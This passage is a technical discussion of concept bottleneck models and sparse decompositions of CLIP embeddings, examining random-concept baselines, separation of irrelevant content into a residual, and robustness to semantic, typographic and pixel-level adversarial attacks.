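Srivastava and colleagues prove this bound for random Gaussian rows. It reaches zero when m = d.

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tested a linear concept classifier with two lists of concepts unrelated to the images: 2,500 strings of random letters, such as "hboxpfschan", and terms from Wikipedia's page on Roman law. The classifier reached more than 85% accuracy on ImageNet-100 with either list. It would have displayed concepts for every picture, but they would not have explained its predictions.

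Tapli and colleagues then inserted a non-linear layer between the embedding and the concept scores, so that the two linear steps no longer merge into one. Accuracy on ImageNet-100 was then about 25 points lower with random strings than with relevant concepts. The concept names therefore affect accuracy, but they probably account for only part of it. A comparable model with relevant concepts scored 82%, which suggests that random strings still gave well over 50%, compared with 1% for guessing. Tapli and colleagues say that their final models need further tests for leakage, which is class information that reaches the classifier without corresponding to the named concepts.

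Some published vocabularies contain concepts that are almost as uninformative as random strings. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) lists examples from three classifiers for bird photographs, including "loud, rasping voice", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse". A photograph can't show a voice, so if "loud, rasping voice" helps to identify a species, its score must come from something else in the picture.

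### How short explanations limit the problem

Srivastava and colleagues respond by limiting how many concepts a classifier may use. They count the non-zero coefficients for each class, average over the classes, and compare models at an average of five. Their random baseline has 512 to 4,096 scores with random weights in place of trained concepts. All the models below use CLIP embeddings, and the figures are accuracies in per cent:

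| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 67.6 | 29.5 | 18.0 | 25.4 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 84.1 | 56.5 | 52.9 | 31.4 |
| LaBo | 78.7 | 44.8 | 24.3 | 42.0 |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6 | 65.7 | 59.7 | 60.4 |

LaBo is another classifier with concepts from a language model. VLG-CBM is Srivastava and colleagues' own method, which trains its concept scores on the output of an object detector. With five concepts per class, all three beat the random baseline, so meaningful concepts help when explanations are short. But the random baseline is still far more accurate than guessing, which would give 0.1% on ImageNet and 0.5% on CUB-200, so the difference from the baseline is more informative than the accuracy.

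A concept bottleneck can also score below the random baseline. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced CLIP with a network already trained on the bird species, random scores reached 68.9% on CUB-200, well above the label-free bottleneck's 53.5%. That network probably separates the species so well that a few random directions are enough to tell many of them apart.

VLG-CBM's lead may also come partly from leakage. During training, the object detector searches each image only for the concepts that a language model listed for the image's class, so a picture of a sparrow can never count as an example of a concept listed only for gulls, even if the concept is visible. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) argues that this lets class information leak into the concept scores.

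None of these results applies directly to sparse codes. The algebra requires concept scores that are linear in x, and z isn't, because the algorithm selects different atoms for different images. SpLiCE's zero-shot accuracy was also far higher with words than with a random Gaussian dictionary. However, zero-shot classification can't adjust to a meaningless dictionary, whereas a trained classifier can learn that a certain combination of random atoms usually indicates a cat. A dictionary of random words would therefore be a useful control for IP-OMP, which relies on a trained classifier. Bhalla and colleagues state that words also outperform other dictionaries for probes, but they report probe scores only for the word dictionary.

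If random words also give good accuracy, accuracy can't count as evidence for the real concepts, although those concepts could still be right. Anyone defending them would need to change the concepts and observe what happens to the prediction.

### Swapping codes between images

*Why Fake?* (2026) describes such a test for networks that detect deepfakes. It splits a network's internal representation of each image into a base component and a set of concept weights. The researchers then combine the base of one image with the concept weights of another and feed the result back into the network. Treating the base as the residual, the new representation is

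x(new) = Dz(target) + r(source)

The prediction should match the network's prediction for the target image if the concepts determine it, and for the source image if the residual does.

The prediction matched the target's in 87.34% of cases. If the detector only chooses between "real" and "fake" and the pairs are random, this is weaker evidence, because about half would match even if the concept weights had no effect. Choosing only pairs with different predictions would avoid this problem. In another experiment, adding or removing concepts corrected 99.8% of the network's mistakes. This shows that the concept weights can control the output, but a large enough change in almost any relevant direction might do the same.

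The swap would work equally well for SpLiCE with CLIP's ordinary zero-shot classifier. It would measure how often the named concepts outweigh the residual when the classifier has access to both, which neither reconstruction error nor a user study can measure. For a classifier that doesn't use CLIP, the concepts first have to describe the classifier's own encoder. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) starts with CLIP's similarities and then adjusts the concept scores until they reconstruct that encoder's activations.

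## Keeping irrelevant content out of the prediction

A sparse code describes the whole image. The code for a duck in front of a forest can contain "forest" as well as "webbed feet", and a linear classifier trained on such codes will use "forest" if that improves its accuracy on the training images. There are two main ways to prevent this. One is to use a broad dictionary, so that the forest appears in the code as a separate concept and someone can delete its weight. The other is to use a dictionary of relevant concepts only, with no atom for "forest", in the hope that the forest ends up in the residual, which the classifier doesn't use.

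### Deleting the forest

Bhalla and colleagues tested concept deletion on Waterbirds, where the training images mostly show land birds on land and water birds on water. A linear probe trained on SpLiCE's codes correctly classified 98% of land birds on land but only 48% of water birds on land. "Bamboo" had the largest average weight of any concept in the training images of land birds, suggesting that the background caused the errors. They then removed the weights on "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every two-word phrase containing "forest". Accuracy rose to 60% for water birds on land and fell to 97% for land birds on land.

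The edit helps, but the probe still misclassifies 40% of water birds on land. Some of these errors may occur because the list left out other words for the same backgrounds, such as "jungle" or "tree trunk".

Bhalla and colleagues don't report results for birds on water, which makes the gain harder to interpret. The deleted concepts presumably counted as evidence for a land bird, so removing them makes "water bird" a more likely answer for any picture taken on land. Adding a constant to the water-bird score would do that too, perhaps with little loss of accuracy for land birds on land. For land birds on water, however, the constant would cause more errors, while deleting forest words should have little effect. The edit also leaves words such as "lake" and "beach" in place, so the probe can still mistake a land bird on water for a water bird.

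### Leaving the snow to the residual

SSCD, by Nguyen and colleagues, uses the other design. Its threat model is the semantic attack, such as adding snow to a picture of a dog, which the researchers consider more realistic than the bounded pixel attacks that most defences address. They reason that a classifier will resist semantic attacks if it relies only on relevant concepts, and they build one in four steps:

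1. Ask a large language model for visual concepts that are relevant to the recognition task.
2. Embed the concepts and the image with a vision-language model, in an aligned space.
3. Use sparse coding to split the image embedding into Dz, a sparse combination of relevant concepts, and r, which should contain everything else, including the attack.
4. Predict the class from z with a linear classifier.

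IP-OMP already combined a concept list from a language model, a sparse code and a linear classifier, so the main novelty is using the residual as a defence. IP-OMP would also be the most informative baseline, because comparing against it would show whether anything beyond that shared design adds protection.

In their abstract, Nguyen and colleagues say that SSCD compares favorably with other methods in robust accuracy on ImageNet, and that they have a theoretical justification for the separation. The abstract doesn't include the theorem, the names of the attacks or baselines, or any accuracies. It is therefore evidence that SSCD did well in the researchers' own tests, but it can't be used to estimate how much SSCD helps or how much it reduces clean accuracy. SSCD was probably a workshop paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, because its address on the conference website has the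 format used for workshop papers. Workshops usually review papers less strictly than the main conference.

Choosing relevant concepts is harder for ImageNet than for a task such as telling land birds from water birds, because fewer concepts are irrelevant to every class when there are more classes. Snow is irrelevant to a dog's breed, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes also include the snowmobile, the snowplow and the dogsled. A single dictionary for all of them would probably need an atom for snow. The classifier would then have to learn not to use that atom for dogs, and adding snow to a picture of a dog could still raise the score for "dogsled".

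### How much of the snow reaches the code

Even if the dictionary has no atom for snow, some of the snow can still reach the code. Suppose that adding snow changes the embedding from x to x + δs, where s is a direction of length 1 and δ is the amount of snow. Let D(S) contain the atoms in the support. The least-squares weights before the attack are D(S)⁺x, where

D(S)⁺ = (D(S)ᵀD(S))⁻¹D(S)ᵀ

If the support stays the same, the attack has these effects:

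change in z = δ D(S)⁺s

change in r = δ (s − D(S)D(S)⁺s)

The change in z is zero only if s is orthogonal to every chosen atom. Leaving the word "snow" out of the dictionary is therefore not enough to keep snow out of the code. The part of s that the relevant atoms can reproduce still goes into the code, and only the rest goes into the residual.

For example, a dog image might have a weight of 1 on the atom "floppy ears", at (1, 0, 0), and 0.5 on "thick fur", at (0, 1, 0). Adding snow with strength δ = 1 along the direction s = (0.2, 0.4, 0.894) raises these weights to 1.2 and 0.9. The residual gains (0, 0, 0.894), which is 80% of the snow's squared length.

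That sounds like a successful separation, but the weight on "thick fur" has nearly doubled. Suppose a classifier chooses between two breeds according to

Labrador score − Samoyed score = z(floppy ears) − 1.5 z(thick fur)

The difference between the class scores is 0.25 before the attack, so the classifier predicts "Labrador". Afterwards it is 1.2 − 1.35 = −0.15, and the prediction changes to "Samoyed". Any δ above 0.625 is enough to change the prediction. Protection therefore depends on how the remaining 20% of the snow affects this difference, and the share that goes into the residual is a poor measure of it.

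The problem is worse if a relevant concept resembles the snow. If the atom for "white fur" has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with s and is the only atom in the support, its weight rises by 0.9δ, and it accounts for 81% (0.9²) of the snow's squared length. The code for a brown dog in the snow could then indicate white fur.

Irrelevant content does much less harm when it has nothing in common with the chosen concepts. In 512 dimensions, a random direction has on average about 2% of its squared length in the space spanned by ten atoms. SSCD should therefore work well against such content, but an attacker can choose content that resembles the chosen concepts.

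When the support contains near-synonyms, a small overlap can have a larger effect on their weights. If two chosen atoms have a similarity of 0.9, a snow component of length 0.1 along the difference between them raises one weight by 0.22 and lowers the other by the same amount. As with "couch" and "sofa", these changes matter mainly if the classifier's coefficients for the two words differ.

### Written words

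Text in an image may be especially hard to confine to the residual. For one of SpLiCE's sample images, the code includes the words on a sign, and Bhalla and colleagues conclude from this image that CLIP prioritizes text over objects. If so, a sign reading "thick fur" could move the image embedding towards the "thick fur" atom, which is in the dictionary because it is relevant, and the residual would absorb little of the change.

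*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) addresses such typographic attacks inside the image encoder, before there is an embedding to decompose. The encoder's attention heads combine information from different regions of the picture. The method finds heads that respond to written words and suppresses them. This restored object classification under attack in five versions of CLIP and on four benchmarks, and reduced general accuracy by less than 1%. An adaptive version suppresses a head only when it is more active than it normally is on clean images.

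This approach is like deleting "forest" from a code, except that it removes the unwanted content earlier. It has the same limitation, because someone has to decide in advance that written words are irrelevant, and they are relevant to tasks such as recognising shops or road signs.

### When the support changes

The formula for the change in z assumes that the attack leaves the support unchanged, but OMP chooses the support after the snow has been added to the image. At each step, it tries to fit whatever snow is left in the residual.

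If we add a third atom to the example, "white fur" at (0, 0, 1), it has a similarity of 0.894 with the snow. The clean picture has no component in that direction, so OMP doesn't select "white fur". With δ = 1, the embedding is (1.2, 0.9, 0.894). If OMP can use three concepts, it selects all three and gives "white fur" a weight of 0.894. The residual, which contained 80% of the snow before we added this atom, is now zero.

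A limit of two concepts would narrowly exclude "white fur", because "thick fur" has a match of 0.9. With slightly more snow, at δ = 1.1, the matches are 0.94 for "thick fur" and 0.98 for "white fur". OMP then selects "white fur" second and stops, so the weight on "thick fur" drops from 0.9 to zero.

The stopping rule therefore affects how much protection the residual provides. Fixing the number of concepts at least limits how many can represent the attack. Stopping only when the residual is short is riskier, because adding snow makes the residual longer, so OMP keeps adding concepts until it has represented most of the snow.

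With the lasso, an unselected concept enters the code when its dot product with the residual would otherwise exceed λ. How far the other atoms are below this threshold therefore indicates how stable the support is. Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora, in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, study a sparse encoder followed by a linear classifier and call a version of this margin the encoder gap. The *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* includes a guarantee for embeddings that are a sum of k atoms plus noise of length at most ν. If λ = 4ν and the coherence μ satisfies

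k < (1 + 1/μ) / 3

the lasso selects no wrong atoms, and every weight is within 7.5ν of its true value.

The guarantee is of little use for concept dictionaries, even if snow counts as part of the noise. At a coherence of 0.9, it doesn't hold for even one relevant concept, and for two it requires a coherence below 0.2. The noise also has to include everything in the clean picture that the relevant concepts fail to explain. If this unexplained part makes up half of the squared length of an embedding of length 1, ν is at least 0.7 and λ is at least 2.8. The lasso would then set every weight to zero, because the dot product of two vectors of length 1 is at most 1.

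### The effect of rescaling

The example also leaves out a step: CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so even snow that is orthogonal to every atom can change the code. If s is also orthogonal to x, adding δs and rescaling divides all the original content by √(1 + δ²). The weights fall to 89% of their former values at δ = 0.5 and to 71% at δ = 1. SpLiCE's rescaling after centring has a similar effect.

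With a fixed number of concepts, OMP still selects the same concepts, and all their weights shrink by the same factor. The prediction can still change if the classifier adds a constant to each class's score. For example, suppose the concepts put "Labrador" ahead by 0.25 and the constants put "Samoyed" ahead by 0.2. At δ = 1, the lead from the concepts falls to 0.18, so the classifier predicts "Samoyed". Dividing the code by its length before classification would prevent this.

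The lasso is more sensitive because λ doesn't shrink with the embedding. If λ is 0.25 and a concept's atom, orthogonal to the others, has a dot product of 0.3 with the clean embedding, the concept gets a weight of 0.05. At δ = 1, the dot product falls to 0.21, which is below λ, so the concept gets a weight of zero.

### Giving the snow its own atom

The same formula shows why a broad dictionary can separate snow better than a restricted one. Suppose the dictionary contains a "snow" atom equal to s, and the support includes it. The least-squares fit then raises the weight on "snow" by δ and changes no other weight, even if "white fur" is also in the support and has a similarity of 0.9 with "snow". Setting the weight on "snow" to zero then removes the attack, apart from any effect of rescaling.

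As with "glasses", it matters when concepts are removed. SpLiCE's Waterbirds edit deletes weights after the fit, whereas restricting the dictionary to relevant concepts is equivalent to deleting the irrelevant atoms before the fit.

A developer could combine the two designs by fitting relevant and irrelevant concepts together but training the classifier only on the weights of the relevant ones. Users would see "snow" in the code and know that the classifier didn't use it. *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks* (Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal, 2022) takes a related approach to bounded pixel attacks. It separates an attacked signal into a clean signal and a perturbation, then classifies the clean signal and identifies the type of attack from the perturbation. Thaker and Vidal also co-authored SSCD.

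A combined dictionary would still miss content that nobody listed, which SSCD's residual is supposed to handle. The word "snow" also probably captures only part of how snow changes an image embedding, since even whole captions have a fairly low similarity to their own images after centring.

Another option is to estimate s from pictures, as the average difference between embeddings of similar scenes with and without snow. Subtracting the component of x along s then removes any change in that direction before the decomposition, whatever the dictionary contains. However, this also damages other concepts, especially those close to s in the embedding space. An atom such as "white fur" with a similarity of 0.9 to s would lose 81% of its squared length, so a Samoyed would lose most of the evidence for its white coat.

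Training a model to separate concepts could help. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2026) uses labels for fewer than 0.1% of examples per concept to attract chosen concepts to directions fixed in advance, while an extra training term encourages separation. A user can then project a concept out of the representation or remove it permanently by changing the model's weights. This works towards the orthogonality that SSCD's design needs, but it requires training the representation, whereas SpLiCE works with an existing CLIP model.

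### Testing against semantic attacks

Robust accuracy is harder to define for semantic attacks than for bounded pixel attacks. A bounded pixel attack has a numerical limit, so two defences can be tested under the same limit. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018) allowed arbitrary changes to an image as long as its meaning stayed the same, but whether a change preserves meaning is a matter of judgement.

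Attackers can now also generate whole scenes, which gives them much more freedom. In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study attacks that generate a misleading image directly from a plain-language instruction. In *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) keep a particular object, such as one corgi with long ears, but change its pose, the viewpoint and the background. They argue that small pixel changes increasingly fail as defences improve, especially when an attack has to work on several classifiers.

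Their attack starts with five or six photographs of an object. They use an image generator to produce 30 more pictures of it in varied scenes, then fine-tune another generator on these new pictures, leaving out the original photographs. This gives a probability distribution p(object) over pictures of the object. A second distribution, p(victim), favors pictures that the classifier under attack assigns to the wrong class chosen by the attacker. They then sample pictures from a distribution proportional to the product of the two:

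p(attack) ∝ p(victim) p(object)

For every object tested, a generator fine-tuned on the varied pictures gave a p(object) closer to p(victim) than one fine-tuned on a single picture. The more the scene may vary, the easier it is to find a picture that shows the object and fools the classifier. A defence's robust accuracy therefore depends heavily on how much variation the test allows.

The same classifier could also look more or less robust depending on which samples are kept. Zhang and colleagues generate several candidates and keep the one for which the classifier ranks the target class highest. When candidates tie, their conservative rule chooses the picture with the lowest probability for that class, to avoid pictures that no longer show the original object, while their aggressive rule chooses the one with the highest probability.

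Changes in pose or viewpoint are also outside SSCD's threat model, because they affect relevant concepts. A corgi's face isn't visible from behind, and snow can cover a dog's paws. The weights on those features should then fall even with a perfect dictionary, and dropping the residual can't restore them.

A fair test would use pairs of generated pictures that differ in irrelevant content, such as snow, but show the same visible features of the object. Comparing generated attacks with ordinary photographs would mix the effect of the snow with that of the image generator. People would need to confirm that both pictures in a pair still show the true class. Training a second classifier to predict the background from the code z alone would also be useful. If it succeeds, z still contains information about the background, and a classifier trained on biased images can learn to use it.

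### Finding misleading concepts

Sparse decomposition can also help someone design an attack. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) applied OMP to the neurons in CLIP's image encoder instead of to image embeddings. They examined each neuron's effect on the final embedding through the later attention heads. That effect was significant for less than 2% of images and lay mostly along a single direction, g.

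They wrote each direction g as Dz plus a remainder, using common English words or image descriptions as atoms. Replacing the effects of a whole layer of neurons with the Dz approximations, using 128 texts per neuron, gave nearly the original accuracy on ImageNet. Many neurons responded to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron's code contained both "yacht" and "cabriolet", a type of car, so a picture of one could raise the score of a class related to the other.

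To exploit such overlaps, the researchers chose a true class and a wrong class and let v be the text embedding of the wrong class minus that of the true one. They selected the 100 neurons whose directions had the largest absolute dot products with v and gave each word j a score:

score(j) = Σₙ z(n)ⱼ (v · g(n))

Here z(n) is the code for neuron n. A word scores highly if it has large weights in the codes of neurons that push the embedding towards the wrong class. The researchers gave the 25 highest-scoring words to a language model, which wrote scene descriptions combining some of them with the true class. An image generator then produced 100 pictures from ten of the descriptions. The researchers ran each experiment three times and removed by hand any picture that showed the wrong class or lacked the true one.

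The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that fooled CLIP when it had to choose between the two classes. For comparison, it includes the results for words whose embeddings were most similar to v and for words from 100 random neurons.

| True class → wrong class | Selected neurons | Most similar words | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
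| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The decompositions clearly helped for dogs and deer. The advantage for birds and frogs is less certain, because the standard deviations over the three runs were 4.5 and 2.9. Most of the pictures did not fool CLIP in every task, but the attack needs little computation, so an attacker can generate many pictures and keep the successful ones.

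Gandelsman and colleagues attacked ordinary zero-shot classification, which uses all of x, so their results don't show how well a classifier based on z would resist. A similar search is possible against such a classifier, however. If a and b are its coefficients for the true and the wrong class, restricted to the concepts in the support, each unit of content s changes the wrong class's lead by

(b − a) · D(S)⁺s

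as long as the support stays the same. An attacker could calculate this for every word in a large vocabulary and generate pictures containing the words with the highest values.

Developers could use the same ranking before releasing a classifier. If "snow" scores highly for Labradors, they can add it to the dictionary as an irrelevant concept or collect more training pictures of Labradors in the snow. Gandelsman and colleagues similarly suggest fine-tuning CLIP on the misleading images their method generates.

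## Pixel attacks and attacks on the concept weights

A bounded pixel attack leaves a picture looking the same, unlike added snow, which anyone can see. A common limit on the change to each pixel value is 2/255, or two steps on the 256-level scale that digital images use for each color. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, so many tiny changes can add up to a large change in x.

### The undefended encoder

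CLIP has almost no resistance to these attacks. *Text as Partial Constraint* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested its zero-shot classifier with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, at a limit of 2/255. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.90% to 0.00%. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) reports 0.27% accuracy on ImageNet for a smaller CLIP at the same limit, and an average of 0.35% over 16 datasets.

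The usual defence is to train the encoder further on attacked images. Cui and colleagues do this while penalising changes in x along directions that the text encoder is sensitive to. Their encoder averaged 35.09% robust accuracy over the 16 datasets, while clean accuracy fell from 65.60% to 59.60%.

Yu and colleagues use core-residual training, which starts from the observation that captions of the same photograph agree on the main content but differ in detail. The method averages the embeddings of several captions and rescales the result to length 1 to get a core. A linear layer learns to predict this core from a single caption. If t is the caption's embedding and h is the predicted core, the caption's residual is

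q = t − (t · h) h

Training pulls x towards the core of its own captions and away from the cores of other images' captions, less sharply when the captions disagree. A penalty of (x · q)² also discourages x from matching q, the caption's residual. The method splits the caption's embedding rather than the image's, so q holds wording that other captions don't share, unlike r, which holds image content that the dictionary doesn't express.

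The table gives averages over 14 datasets, as percentages. Adv-W2S, which also trains on attacked images, is the strongest earlier method on both measures.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 73.08 | 0.01 |
| Adv-W2S | 68.75 | 48.38 |
| Core-residual training | 76.19 | 52.03 |

The source of this robustness is unclear. The training loss, as published, uses no attacked images, and the theorem covers changes to captions, not pixels. Removing the penalty on q lowered robust accuracy on ImageNet only from 64.05% to 62.34%, and replacing the core with a single caption's embedding lowered it to 62.47%. With either of the method's main ideas removed, the encoder was still more than 60 points above standard CLIP. The paper also gives the limit on pixel changes as 2/255 with its results but 4/255 in an appendix. Other researchers should reproduce the result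 before anyone treats it as evidence that suppressing a residual protects against pixel attacks.

Both of these defences retrain the encoder. A sparse decomposition leaves the encoder unchanged and alters only what the classifier does with x, so any protection it offers must come from discarding r.

### What the residual absorbs

The argument for protection is that a pixel attack spreads the change it makes to the embedding over all directions. In 512 dimensions, ten atoms capture only about 2% of the squared length of that change, so nearly all of it goes into the residual.

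However, an ordinary linear probe has this protection too, because it compares two classes along a single direction, which captures on average 1/512 (0.2%) of a random change's squared length. CLIP's robust accuracy is close to zero because attackers don't choose directions at random. The argument shows that a sparse code resists random noise, which is much easier than resisting an attack.

An attacker can instead push x along the atoms. Let w hold the difference between two classes' coefficients for the concepts in the support. While the support stays the same, the difference between the class scores, apart from any constant, is

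w · z = g · x, where g = (D(S)⁺)ᵀw

The sparse classifier therefore behaves like a linear probe with weight vector g. Since g is a combination of the chosen atoms, a change along g alters the concept weights but not r. If the first class leads by m, the shortest change that cancels the lead has length m/‖g‖.

The dog in the snow example has weights of 1 on "floppy ears" and 0.5 on "thick fur". "Labrador" leads "Samoyed" by 0.25, and g is (1, −1.5, 0), which has length 1.80. A change of length 0.14 is enough to cancel the lead, compared with 0.625 for snow. The weights become 0.92 and 0.62, so the explanation looks almost the same, but any further change in the same direction changes the prediction.

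Near-synonyms can make the attack easier. Suppose w is 1 for one atom and −1 for another. If the atoms are orthogonal, ‖g‖ is 1.4, but if their similarity is 0.9, ‖g‖ is 4.5. For the same lead, the attacker then needs a change less than a third as large.

Using text embeddings as atoms also helps the attacker. Cui and colleagues point out that changing the image embedding x by Δ changes its relative similarity to two texts a and b by (a − b) · Δ. An attacker therefore needs to move x along differences between text embeddings to change a zero-shot prediction. A dictionary of words that preserves the differences between classes also preserves an attack along them.

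Attackers can steer CLIP's embeddings towards a chosen text without using a recognisable picture. *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) produced nearly blank images with a few coloured dots. For most of the chosen texts, an open version of CLIP matched the image to the intended text better than to any other candidate. The changes are few but not small, so these aren't bounded pixel attacks. *SPOOK* didn't compute sparse codes, but atoms are text embeddings too, so a similar image could probably put a chosen concept into a code when the picture doesn't show it.

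### When the support survives

A small enough change in x can't alter the support. Suppose that an attack changes x by a vector of length ν. In OMP's first round, each atom has length 1, so its dot product with x changes by at most ν. If the best atom leads the second-best by more than 2ν, it still wins. The next residual then changes by at most ν, because removing the part that the chosen atoms explain can't lengthen the change. The same reasoning applies in every round, so the support survives if

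ν < half of the smallest lead in any round

The lasso has a similar property. Its residual is the point closest to x among all vectors whose dot product with every atom is at most λ. These vectors form a convex set, so moving x by ν moves the residual by at most ν. An unselected concept stays out of the code if its dot product with the residual is below λ − ν. At λ = 0.25 and ν = 0.1, only concepts with a dot product above 0.15 can enter. The distance between an unselected concept's dot product and λ is related to the encoder gap of Sulam and colleagues. Selected concepts can still drop out, since a small weight can fall to zero.

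The prediction can change even when the support stays the same. In the dog example, suppose OMP chooses two concepts from "floppy ears", "thick fur" and "white fur". The winning atom leads by 0.5 in both rounds, so no change shorter than 0.25 can alter the support. But a change just longer than 0.14 can reverse the prediction while OMP still selects the same two concepts. To guarantee that both the support and the prediction stay the same, ν must be below both half the smallest lead and m/‖g‖.

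With a large vocabulary, the leads are probably much smaller. Among 15,000 random atoms in 512 dimensions, the best match with a vector of length 1 leads the second-best by only about 0.01 on average. With that lead, the support would be guaranteed to stay the same only for changes shorter than 0.005. Words aren't random, and the word for the main object in a photograph may have a large lead in the first round. But later rounds match words to what is left of the embedding, and near-synonyms have similar scores.

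These conditions limit the change in the embedding x, but the attacker's limit applies to pixels. Connecting the two requires a bound on how much a pixel change within the attacker's limit can change x. Results for undefended CLIP show that pixel changes of at most 2/255 can shift x enough to change nearly every prediction.

### Certificates that start from pixels

Randomised smoothing avoids the need for such a bound. The program adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the leading class has probability pA of winning on a noisy copy and the runner-up has pB, the vote stays the same for any change to the pixels shorter than

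(σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The method works for any classifier, including one that contains OMP. At IP-OMP's speed of about 0.02 seconds per ten-concept code, decomposing 1,000 noisy copies would take around 20 seconds.

The guarantee would be too weak for the attacks above. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, it covers changes up to length 0.32. Changing all 150,528 values by 2/255 gives a length of 3.04, more than nine times that limit.

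Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, derive a certificate for a simpler case. Their first step is a fixed linear projection of the pixels, and a linear classifier then acts on the result. Together, the two steps give each pixel j a weight vⱼ in the score. Changing every pixel by at most ε can change the score by at most

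ε (|v₁| + |v₂| + …)

so the prediction is safe if the classifier's lead is larger than this.

They compare principal component analysis (PCA), whose components use all the pixels, with sparse PCA, whose components use only a few. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with 784 pixels each, sparse PCA kept about 5% of the weights in each component, or roughly 39. The absolute weights of a component of length 1 sum to at most 28 (√784) if it uses every pixel, but at most 6.2 (√39) if it uses 39. Sparsity therefore limits how much an attacker can gain from tiny changes to many pixels, provided the classifier's margin doesn't shrink as well.

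The tests support this. A one-step attack that changed pixels by up to 0.1 of their range reduced accuracy on MNIST to below 80% with PCA, but accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At 0.2, accuracy was near chance with PCA and about 70% with sparse PCA. Sparse PCA also did better at distinguishing airplanes from frogs in small grayscale images. These tests used a small non-linear network after the projection, so the exact certificates don't apply to them.

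The result doesn't carry over to concept codes, because they are sparse in a different sense. In sparse PCA, each component depends on few pixels. A concept code has few nonzero weights, but each one can depend on every pixel through CLIP's encoder, so the sum that has to be small for the certificate can still be large.

### Attacks on concept scores

*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (Sridhar, 2026) calculates how far the scores in a concept bottleneck model must move to change its prediction. The model recognises 15 bird species from 312 attributes, each with a score between 0 and 1. For a linear classifier, this distance is the lead divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' coefficient vectors, the same type of formula as m/‖g‖. The reported distance was only 0.46, but this is a shift in the concept scores, and we can't infer from it how large a change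 in the pixels would be needed.

Sridhar's defence, SPECTRA, adds a training term that rewards larger distances. In the abstract, Sridhar claims that it increases the distance to more than 4,200 while keeping accuracy within 2.2% of the original. In the results table, however, the setting that reaches that distance is 61.6% accurate, compared with 72.2% without the defence. The setting Sridhar recommends is 70.2% accurate and has a distance of 14.3.

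The figure of 4,200 also can't be an ordinary distance between possible scores, because two lists of 312 numbers between 0 and 1 are at most 17.7 apart (√312). If a bird needed a larger shift than that, no possible scores could change its prediction, and the classifier would give the same answer for every bird, which contradicts its 61.6% accuracy. For pixel attacks, the paper shows two pictures on which the defended model kept its prediction, but it doesn't report robust accuracy.

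In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a concept bottleneck with an ordinary classifier built on the same network. They attacked both using an image generator, either by slightly changing the generator's input vector or by switching concepts such as a bird's markings on and off. On generated bird images, the bottleneck resisted attacks on the input vector better than the ordinary classifier but was more vulnerable to attacks on the concepts.

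This pattern fits the algebra above, since a bottleneck can filter out some changes and still respond to those that affect its concepts. It didn't hold for every measure, though. When the changes were random instead of deliberate attacks, the bottleneck's predictions for birds changed more often in both settings, although only the difference for five switched concepts was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The size of the change in the bottleneck's own scores was a better guide to changed predictions than the number of switched concepts. Zhang and colleagues tested only generated images on which both classifiers initially agreed, and they don't present their results as a substitute for pixel attacks.

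Attackers can also target the explanation without changing the prediction. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) studied this in language models by replacing or adding a single token (a word or part of a word) and measuring how the set of active concepts changed. In one example, replacing one token doubled the overlap between the concepts of two unrelated texts. In most of the scenarios tested, such changes could manipulate the concepts without much effect on the language model's own activations.

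Their autoencoders compute a code with one linear layer and a threshold, whereas OMP and the lasso fit the concepts jointly, and changing a token is different from changing pixels. But sparse codes of images have the same weakness if one atom is chosen over another by only a small margin, because a slight change in x can then replace one concept with another. This matters most when a code only accompanies CLIP's ordinary classifier, since an attacker could then make the reasons look harmless while keeping the prediction, or change the prediction while keeping the reasons.

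Adding written words to a picture is a simpler way to change the weights, since SpLiCE's codes can pick up text. A sign reading "thick fur" could raise that concept's weight without any calculation or access to the model, though it isn't a bounded pixel attack. The code would be partly correct, because the words are in the picture, but it would be a mistake to treat them as evidence of fur. A tester could measure this weakness by adding each concept's name to photographs that don't show the concept and recording how much its weight rises. Adding unrelated words of similar length would show how much of the rise comes from covering part of the picture.

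### What a robustness test needs

In a fair test, the attacker knows the encoder, the dictionary, the solver's settings and the classifier. Testing the sparse classifier on images made to attack ordinary CLIP isn't enough, because those attacks may move x in directions that the sparse code discards.

The solver doesn't prevent gradient-based attacks. While the support stays the same, the gradient of the score difference with respect to x is g for both the lasso and OMP. The attacker can backpropagate g through the encoder to find which pixels to change, recomputing g whenever the support changes. If the solver is ADMM, the attacker can also differentiate through its iterations.

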